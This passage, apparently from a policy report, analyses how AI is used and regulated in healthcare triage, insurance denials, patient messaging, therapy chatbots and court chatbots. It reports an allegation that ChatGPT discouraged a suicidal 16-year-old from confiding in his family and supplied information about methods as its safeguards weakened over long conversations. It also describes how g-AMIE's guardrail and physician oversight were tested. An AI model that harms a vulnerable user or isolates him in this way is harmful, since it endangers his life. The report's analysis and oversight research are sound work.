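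The National Union of Healthcare Workers' complaint against Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its members, describes such a form (NUHW, 2026). According to the union, Kaiser members in Northern California who called about mental health care used to speak to a licensed therapist for 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist took a brief history, asked about self-harm, made a preliminary diagnosis and decided how soon the person needed an appointment. In late 2023, Kaiser introduced an online "e-visit" for anxiety and depression.

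The e-visit has up to 15 multiple-choice questions about the past two weeks. Eight come from the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on depression, and seven from the GAD-7, its equivalent for anxiety. The complaint reports four visits from April to June 2026, with answers that ranged from minimal to severe symptoms:

| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the tool offered |
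|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management support, self-care apps, health classes or the local clinic's contact details |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company, Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

The union objects that a single point can separate "mild" from "moderate" depression. In these visits, that boundary made no difference because mild and moderate scores led to the same offer. The boundary between minimal and mild mattered more because it determined whether a person was offered apps or therapy. The tool ended the questionnaire after only four questions for the person with minimal scores.

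When one person gave the most severe answer to every question, the tool offered links for booking therapy but didn't indicate how soon they should be seen. The union says someone with such severe symptoms may need emergency care or an appointment within 48 hours.

The form also leaves out the ninth PHQ-9 question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Instead, the opening page tells people who are thinking of harming themselves to call their local clinic. This relies on patients to recognise and admit the danger before they start. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist on the union's bargaining committee, points out in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) that people with depression often play down their symptoms.

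Kaiser, which denies that AI makes its clinical decisions, says in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* that the e-visit connects members to care more quickly and is only one way to get care. Every screen gives a phone number for a live person. In an earlier blog post, Kaiser said that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and that members get a response within four hours. The union's screenshots show recommendations within seconds. A professional may still have read the answers, but only after the patient had the recommendation.

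### What part AI played at Kaiser

Nobody has publicly established that the e-visit uses AI. Kaiser has not explained the technology, and a fixed table of scores could have produced all four results just as quickly.

Another part of the dispute mainly concerns people following scripts. In an earlier complaint, NUHW (2025) objected that Kaiser had assigned telephone triage to clerical staff without clinical licences. The union says these calls typically last less than three minutes. The clerks ask set questions about symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and an algorithm determines where they send the caller. Kaiser says it trains them to pass emergencies to clinical staff.

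California law already allows such clerks to ask questions on behalf of licensed staff, but forbids them to use the answers to assess a patient or decide when that patient needs to be seen. SB 903's triage clause would have set a similar limit for AI. A rule that separates collecting answers from acting on them works equally well for a clerk, a scoring table and a language model.

The evidence that the new system has harmed patients is weaker than the evidence of how it works. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that the patients she sees, typically about two weeks after triage, now have much more serious symptoms. She blames wrong decisions by the software or the phone operators. Kaiser moved her from triage to other duties in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026). *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting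 patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that one triage team has shrunk from nine people to three. These therapists know the work firsthand, but their jobs are also at stake. Settling the question would require comparing how often the tool, the clerks and licensed clinicians misjudge similar patients.

By early September, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services, according to *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026).

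### How an estimate can lead to a denial

Insurance claims are closer still to a decision about care, because many patients can't afford treatment that their insurer won't cover. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth reviews stays in nursing facilities with the help of software called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process roughly as follows:

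1. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay, based on similar patients in the past.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
3. The coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician.
4. The physician decides whether the plan will keep paying. Only a physician can refuse.

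UnitedHealth says its physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse cover. Even if that is right, its estimate can affect the outcome. An early review date gives the company an early chance to stop paying, and a coordinator who expected the patient to leave by then may be quicker to refer the case.

The estimate would matter more if managers expected staff to match it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave coordinators little room for their own judgment. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. If STAT's account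 is correct, a forecast meant for planning became a target for ending care, which would be leakage by reuse.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the company covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

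News stories and social media posts often give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90%. Potter explains that this figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most.

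The reversal rate is also high across Medicare Advantage plans as a whole. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The reversals suggest that insurers refuse a lot of care they should cover, but can't show how much of the problem comes from one algorithm.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. The company adopted them together, so this figure can't separate their effects either.

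The court has not decided whether nH Predict denied anyone cover. In 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose documents on the tool's purpose and use, the work of its internal AI review board, and how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. It did not have to disclose the source code or data. The documents on pay and evaluation may well be more useful than those, because they could show whether staff were free to depart from the tool's estimate.

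The two sides were still arguing over UnitedHealth's defences in August (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

### California's limit on automated denials

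California restricts this use of software through SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, AI, an algorithm or any other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that judgment after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

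SB 1120 regulates a decision, so it applies whether or not the software communicates with the patient. It also covers simple algorithms, which avoids the argument over whether a scoring table counts as AI. Its ban on delays by software is useful too, because an unanswered request can leave a patient without treatment, just as a refusal can. The law is less clear on automatic approvals. It doesn't list them among the things software may not do, but it reserves every determination of medical necessity for professionals.

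Requiring a physician to decide is not enough if the physician barely looks at the case. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. SB 1120's requirement to consider individual circumstances seems to rule this out, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent on each case.

The Kaiser complaint may test how far SB 1120 extends. NUHW argues that the e-visit determines coverage because members can't get covered therapy without a referral. Kaiser could reply that the law governs reviews of requests for treatment, and that a member who fills in a questionnaire hasn't requested any yet. The law may also do little for Californians in Medicare Advantage plans, since federal law overrides many state rules for those plans.

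### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval before providing it. Traditional Medicare rarely required this until January 2026, when the government began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 41 types of service that the government considers vulnerable to fraud, waste or abuse, and encourages the private companies reviewing requests to use AI.

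Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the AI companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when requests don't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard may have little effect if patients appeal as rarely as they do in private Medicare plans.

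The first safeguard does not address delays, because an unanswered request is not a denial. In February, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that government records contain reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sued to obtain the records. Hanson notes that the government's warning letters to the companies do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

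Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that used electronic health records to compare how much care patients received in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months.

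Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of other services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. Levin-Scherz describes the targeted services as low-value care that might still help some patients. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary. They also could not tell how much of the drop was due to AI, because they compared states that had the whole programme with states that did not.

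One of the researchers, Michael Barnett, suggests that doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. If some have stopped requesting treatments they expect a contractor to refuse, the programme reduces care without producing a denial for anyone to review.

The pilot was still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate voted down an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had earlier approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. Congress could return to the question when temporary government funding expires on 11 December. Unless Congress intervenes, the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

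### Whether a short list of exceptions is enough

The patients in the scheduling and insurance cases never talked to the software that affected them. Kaiser's members fill in a form and read a recommendation, but they don't converse with the tool, and a clinic could easily describe such a form as part of booking. A rule that restricts only conversations with patients would therefore allow all three kinds of software to work alone.

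Supporters of communication categories can reply that most office tasks are harmless, which is probably true. These cases attracted attention because somebody suspected a problem, so they are weak evidence of how often office software causes harm. Assessing every reminder and invoice would also take staff time away from the few dangerous tasks. It may be enough to allow office work in general and list the exceptions, as SB 903 did with triage.

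The wording of the list matters. An exception for triage might not cover no-show scores, which don't measure medical urgency. An exception for denials would miss the delays in WISeR, and it would also miss nH Predict if that software only helps set review dates. A better exception would cover any software whose output affects how soon people get care, what care they are offered or whether an insurer pays for it. It would usually not cover reminders and invoices.

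Each exception also needs a suitable check. A clinician who reads each e-visit questionnaire before the patient gets a recommendation may well spot someone in danger. A receptionist who approves each appointment would be unlikely to notice a racial gap in waiting times, because every booking looks reasonable by itself, so the clinic would have to compare waits across racial groups. An insurer would need to count unanswered requests as well as refusals, and record how long each patient has been waiting.

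## Direct contact with patients

Communication-based schemes are strictest about direct contact, in which the AI's words reach the patient. But direct contact includes three arrangements that give software very different amounts of autonomy:

- Drafted replies: the AI writes an answer to a patient's message, and a clinician edits and sends it.
- Guarded intake: the AI talks to the patient and takes a medical history, but it gives no advice until a clinician has reviewed the case.
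- Direct advice: the AI advises or treats the patient itself, as a therapy chatbot does, or the software in Utah's prescription pilot.

A rule that treats all three the same way will either ban a draft that a doctor has carefully rewritten or allow a chatbot that nobody supervises.

### California's label for AI-written messages

California's AB 3030, a 2024 law reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health, whether written or spoken, and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, at the start and end of a phone call, and throughout an online chat or video. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters don't need one.

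The clinic can also leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't define "reviewed". A doctor who checks the patient's record before sending a reply qualifies for the exemption, and one who skims the draft for five seconds probably does too.

On its own, AB 3030 would let a clinic's software explain a biopsy result to a patient without anyone checking the message, as long as it carried the required label. AB 1979, a broader law Newsom signed in 2026, bars AI from independently performing functions that require a licence. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, the July version of that bill still allowed automated communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders and notices of changes to a health record. Software could therefore tell a patient that a result had arrived, but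 a professional would probably have to explain what it meant.

Labeling a reply as AI-written can make patients less satisfied. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 people. Respondents preferred AI-written replies to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply than when told a human had. More than 75% were satisfied either way. Clinics therefore have a reason to review AI-written replies rather than label them, and to make the review as quick as possible.

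Patients' preferences are poor evidence of safety. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

### What doctors miss in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested the review of AI drafts in a simulation published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

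- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

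A doctor can find a misspelled drug name by reading the draft, but has to go back to the patient's message to notice what the draft ignored. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply about stomach bugs, which was fluent and contained nothing that looked wrong. Clinicians who check AI-drafted notes also struggle to spot omissions, but they have at least just met the patient.

The study was small, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies. They all worked from drafts, so nobody can tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own answer. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less watchful. If so, a more accurate model could make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. If a model drafts 1,000 replies a month for a clinic, ten contain a serious error, and the doctors miss two-thirds of those ten,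 six or seven reach patients. A model with half as many errors would reduce that to about three, but only if the doctors stayed as alert.

Bad advice from AI can also make clinicians perform worse. The legislator who introduced AB 1979 cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model assisted them.

### Drafts in real inboxes

Clinicians seem to accept drafts less readily at work than in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York for ten months. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Replies went out 6.76% faster, but staff had more to read because the system wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered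 messaging in healthcare settings* reports a total of more than 55,000 messages.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. The clinicians started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, but often deleted nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. Those replies took a median of 74 seconds to write, compared with 88 seconds for replies written from scratch. But clinicians also spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34, so the total time was about the same.

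In one of the Dutch examples, the draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician explained what would happen if the result was high and changed the wait to four weeks, a correction that a reviewer editing only the wording would not have made.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that their results imply safe use, but they measured edits and time, not how many mistakes reached patients. Heavy editing is encouraging, but a clinician may reject several drafts for being long-winded and still send one that misses a blood clot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in hospital pilots used few drafts, that nearly all drafts needed edits, and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

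AI drafts are particularly weak at asking patients for more information. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that expert clinicians wrote without the usual time pressure. On 300 real patient messages, drafts from three small models with no special training covered 26% of what the experts' replies contained, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything the experts wrote. After training on past conversations, the models' drafts needed less deleting, with 15% of their content matching, but left out more, covering only 16% of the experts' content.

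The questions missing from the drafts are a safety problem, even though a draft can differ from an expert's reply without being wrong and the models in this study are well behind current ones. If a patient reports back pain and the draft recommends rest without asking about numbness or fever, the reply may be dangerous even if every sentence in it is correct.

How clinicians edit also affects the result. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye doctors to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some directly, and told the AI what to change in others. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors, presumably because the AI rewrote the text and the doctor then had to check it again.

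A rule for drafted replies should therefore specify what the reviewer does. It could require the clinician to read the patient's message before the draft appears. It could also bar the software from drafting replies to messages that mention warning signs, such as chest pain or a swollen leg, and require that those messages go straight to a nurse. A clinic could test how well its clinicians review drafts by repeating Biro's exercise with faulty drafts in a practice inbox.

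### An AI that asks questions but withholds advice

Guarded intake gives the AI more autonomy because nobody reads its messages before the patient does. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. The guarded version, g-AMIE, works as follows:

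1. One component questions the patient by text about symptoms, medicines and medical history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it keeps from the patient, and asks further questions to narrow the list.
2. Before each message reaches the patient, a separate guardrail component checks it for individual medical advice. If it finds any, it rewrites the message, up to three times.
3. At the end, g-AMIE summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
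4. It writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message telling the patient about them.
5. A physician reads and edits these, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Individual medical advice means a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation for managing their condition, such as a drug, test, referral or change in lifestyle. The researchers didn't rely only on instructing the first component to avoid giving such advice, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give them one.

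Even people find the line hard to draw. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations to build the guardrail, and they agreed on 80% of them. The guardrail matched the final labels about 96% of the time. That is a good score for a single message, but the conversations averaged about 13 labelled turns. If the errors were independent, the guardrail would misjudge at least one turn in around 41% of conversations (1 − 0.96¹³). Far fewer conversations should contain actual advice, because many of those errors would be false alarms and the first component had been told to avoid advice.

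### How often advice slipped through

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. The actors had instructions to raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis. The actors also consulted a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Both groups had to follow the same restriction as g-AMIE. Independent physicians then rated the consultations.

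| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultation definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct, as judged by an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervising physician accepted the message to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
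| Good overall quality after the supervising physician's review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

This directly measures leakage by drift, here from permitted history-taking into restricted advice. The drift happened, at least arguably, in six of g-AMIE's 60 consultations, usually once in each. In the paper's example, which is mild, a patient gave a blood pressure reading and g-AMIE said a more detailed log would be helpful. When another patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss possible diagnoses.

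The early-career physicians drifted into giving advice more often than g-AMIE did. One told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood tests because her dose needed adjusting, before the supervising physician had approved the plan. The restriction was unnatural for doctors, who learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and normally share their conclusions, and nobody had trained them to work under it. The comparison suggests that a patient's questions draw almost anyone towards giving advice, and that an instruction not to give it is a weak safeguard for people too, but it doesn't show that g-AMIE is safer than a doctor.

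Sixty consultations with no definite breaches are too few to establish how rare serious slips are, since the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. A single rater judged each consultation, even though the medical students had often disagreed about what counts as advice. All the patients were actors, and Google's parent company funded the study and employs the researchers. A clinic that wanted to use such a system would need several people to rate a few hundred of its own conversations.

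### What the supervising physicians added

The physicians who reviewed the cases preferred working with g-AMIE. They rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when they worked with nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 65% with early-career physicians. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. But g-AMIE's notes were long, and the reviewers found editing them mentally demanding.

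According to the independent raters, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The raters also thought the reviewers had edited the message to the patient inappropriately in 43.3% of cases. But the reviewers reliably corrected invented details and often added a recommendation for more urgent care. They had no training for the task and couldn't ask the patient questions, so better working conditions might improve these results.

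In Biro's simulation, physicians left most errors in place, while these physicians sometimes replaced a good diagnosis with a worse one. Both results are evidence against a rule that assumes an output is safe because a doctor has approved it. Review also keeps a licensed person accountable for the decision, which a clinic may want even when the doctor's edits don't improve accuracy.

Withholding advice can be dangerous. Taken literally, the study's definition would prevent the AI from telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, because that is a recommendation for managing their condition. The physician might not open the case for hours. Several of the supervising physicians asked for a way to refer patients directly to emergency care. A rule for guarded intake should let the AI tell patients to seek emergency help without waiting for approval, and should require it to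 alert a person when it does.

### Chatbots that provide therapy

Therapy chatbots exist to give advice, so a guardrail that blocked advice would defeat their purpose. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of one, Therabot, in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more in the group that used the chatbot.

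Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is, because people often feel better when they receive any attention and expect it to help. The trial therefore can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. But a waiting list is roughly the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment.

Therabot also had oversight, which Vedadi and colleagues describe as a mix of automated checks and human monitoring that could send a conversation to a clinician within minutes. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot. The same software sold without the clinicians would be a different and less tested service.

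Most people who discuss their mental health with AI probably use general chatbots, which were not designed as treatment. *Responsible AI in mental healthcare* (Schoene, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI conversations may reinforce delusions or emotional dependence, especially in vulnerable users. The best-known allegation of harm concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide, and that it discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about methods.

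These are allegations, and one case can't show how often such conversations harm or help. But the complaint describes leakage by drift, over months instead of minutes. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A safety test made up of single questions would not detect this.

### What a ban costs and prevents

A ban on AI therapy, such as the one in Illinois, stops companies from selling unsupervised chatbots to people who believe they are getting professional care, and stops clinics from replacing their therapists with software to save money. These protections matter because a patient in distress will struggle to judge whether a product works, and few products have been tested in a trial like Therabot's.

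A ban mainly harms people who can't get a therapist. Schoene and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 60% of psychologists had no openings for new patients, and report that more than 60% of rural US counties have no psychiatrist. Someone who loses access to a supervised chatbot may find a human therapist, go without help or turn to a general chatbot that the ban doesn't cover.

If many people turn to general chatbots, the ban could increase the harm it was meant to prevent. It would remove products whose makers could be required to monitor conversations, leaving people with general chatbots that nobody designed for treatment. Users might also lose privacy. The July version of AB 1979 extended California's medical confidentiality law to chatbots marketed as supporting health services, which would probably exclude a general assistant used for the same purpose.

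Researchers could estimate how many people switch by surveying people with depression in Illinois and in a similar state without a ban, asking where they sought help before and after the Illinois law took effect. Without such evidence, the claims that bans protect patients and that bans drive them to worse products both rest largely on assumptions about how people respond to a ban.

States can also regulate therapy chatbots without banning them. Schoene and colleagues describe a Utah law, HB 452, that requires transparency and oversight by licensed professionals, and prohibits deceptive advertising and the sale of users' data. These rules are closer to the conditions under which Therabot was tested than a ban or an open market would be. The law's value depends on what the oversight involves. At a workshop run by Schoene and colleagues, the 14 survey respondents agreed that mental health AI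 needs human oversight, but few explained how to maintain or enforce it.

### When a routine message turns serious

Suppose a patient texts a therapy clinic's scheduling software to move Thursday's appointment. The software offers Tuesday, and the patient replies that they probably won't be around next week. That could easily mean a holiday, so the software offers a date later in the month. The patient answers, "Don't bother. Everyone will be better off without me."

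Almost any rule would class this exchange as office work until the last message. A tool that recognises only scheduling requests might treat "don't bother" as a cancellation, free the slot and send a cheerful confirmation. The clinic would then have cancelled the patient's next contact with a therapist. A more capable chatbot might start to counsel the patient, which would be therapy with no therapist involved.

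Patients don't sort their messages into categories. They write to whichever address gets them a reply, and an appointment is often connected to the problem they most want to talk about. *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events*, a study of patient portal messages, notes that people may disclose things they would not share publicly because portals are confidential and allow long messages.

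Both kinds of scheme would probably have let the scheduling software work alone, so the rule also needs a provision that takes effect during the conversation. When a message suggests that someone may be in danger, the software should do the following:

- Stop the routine task, keep the existing appointment and leave the conversation open.
- Immediately send a short message that clinicians wrote in advance. It should give the emergency number and a crisis line, and tell the patient who will contact them and how soon.
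- Alert a named person on duty and show them the whole conversation. If that person doesn't respond within a few minutes, the alert should go to someone else.
- Leave any assessment of the danger, and any counselling, to that person.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI tools for clinicians, likewise calls for a clear escalation route for patient messages. Some services can respond within minutes. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The delayed review that suits g-AMIE would be much too slow here.

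A small clinic may have nobody on duty at night. It could pay an outside crisis service to take the alerts, or stop accepting free text outside opening hours and let patients choose a new appointment time from a list. The list would be less convenient, but the clinic wouldn't invite messages that nobody could answer.

The clinic also has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. The patient's remark about not being around next week was ambiguous, and software that raised an alarm at every such phrase would flag many patients who were only going on holiday. Software that waited for the word "suicide" would miss this patient. A reasonable compromise is to send ambiguous remarks to a receptionist, who can ask a simple question, and reserve the urgent alert for messages like the last one. Each false alarm takes up a few minutes, so the threshold should be low, but not so low that staff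 begin to ignore the alerts.

The same exchange causes a smaller problem under AB 3030. A chat about scheduling doesn't need a disclaimer, but it may need one once the software writes about the patient's health. Because a chat disclaimer has to be visible throughout, the simplest solution is to display it from the first message.

Before patients use the software, staff can test it with practice conversations that begin with a booking and turn serious at different points, some openly and some through hints. They should record how many of these the software detects and how long a person takes to reply, because detection is of little use if nobody reads the alert until after the weekend.

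## Legal work: information, advice and court filings

American courts limited what clerks could say by type of communication long before AI. Clerks may give the public legal information but not legal advice, and Alaska's courts now apply much the same rule to a chatbot. In *No Legal Advice From Court Personnel* (1995), John Greacen, then clerk of the federal bankruptcy court in New Mexico, argued that the phrase "legal advice" had no inherent meaning. He listed nine questions that clerks often hear and guessed that most clerks would answer four and refuse five. But clerks in the same court would disagree, and the same clerk might decide differently on another day. The vagueness also let clerks help people they liked and refuse people they disliked.

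Greacen proposed that court staff explain how to do something a person has already chosen to do, but never advise them whether to do it. As a rough test, clerks can answer questions that begin "Can I?" or "How do I?" but not "Should I?" A clerk can't know enough about someone's situation to judge what is best for them, and owes the same duty to their opponent.

### Deadlines and decisions

Suppose someone receives court papers about an unpaid debt on Monday 2 March, and the court's rules allow 21 days to file an answer, a written response to the claim. If they ask a court clerk what the deadline is, they are asking for information, and the clerk can reply that it is 23 March. If they ask whether they should file an answer, they are asking for advice. The right choice depends on whether they owe the money, what defences they have and whether settling would be cheaper, so the clerk should suggest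 a lawyer.

Someone who asks "Do I have to do anything else?" is asking for both information and advice. Greacen's model reply states that "The court's rules do not require you to file anything further", then refuses to say whether the person should file something anyway.

Even stating the deadline can require judgment. If somebody left the papers with a neighbour, the clerk would have to decide whether the 21 days had started. Mann and Calhoun (2025), in *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information*, a presentation for court staff in Arkansas, count interpreting a court rule as legal advice. Greacen (2022), in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, acknowledges that courts have widely adopted the distinction between information and advice but define it differently. A company that sells one chatbot to several states therefore can't rely on a single definition.

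A clerk is allowed to answer the deadline question, but if the clerk says 30 March by mistake, the person may lose by default, without the court hearing their defence. Courts often refuse to excuse such mistakes. Greacen quotes a Massachusetts appeals court that knew of no authority for excusing someone who had relied on a clerk's incorrect advice. Bad advice about whether to file can lose the case too, but the person has until 23 March to reconsider. A court that uses a chatbot could let it state the general rule and link to the text, and have a clerk confirm the date in each case.

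### Chatbots run by courts and cities

In January 2026, Alaska's courts released a chatbot called AVA for people dealing with probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's estate. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot explains procedures and identifies useful forms. It doesn't give legal advice, tell people what to do, predict what will happen in a case, review documents or file anything. It answers only from the court's own web pages, and each answer links to the pages it used so people can check it.

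Telling someone which form to use is close to legal advice, because the right form depends on the facts of the estate. The developers knew that people would ask. Their test questions included one about which probate form to submit, according to an NBC News report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

The team tested AVA with 91 questions and rated each answer for accuracy and clarity. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles in early tests. LawDroid, the company that built AVA with the courts, refined the answers over several rounds, and the team then cut the list to 15 questions for ongoing checks. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, describes this process but gives no accuracy score.

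Even a perfect score on 15 questions would be weak evidence that AVA is accurate, because a chatbot with an 18% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 15 correctly (0.82¹⁵). A chatbot with an error rate of only 3% would have about a 6% chance of answering all 91 correctly. The 15 questions can show that an update has broken something, but the court would need all 91 to estimate how often AVA is wrong.

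Thomson Reuters reports that the team behind another legal chatbot reached 99% accuracy through repeated testing. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 answers would be wrong. A wrong answer about when a claim expires could do more harm than one about what an executor is, so a court should report errors about deadlines separately.

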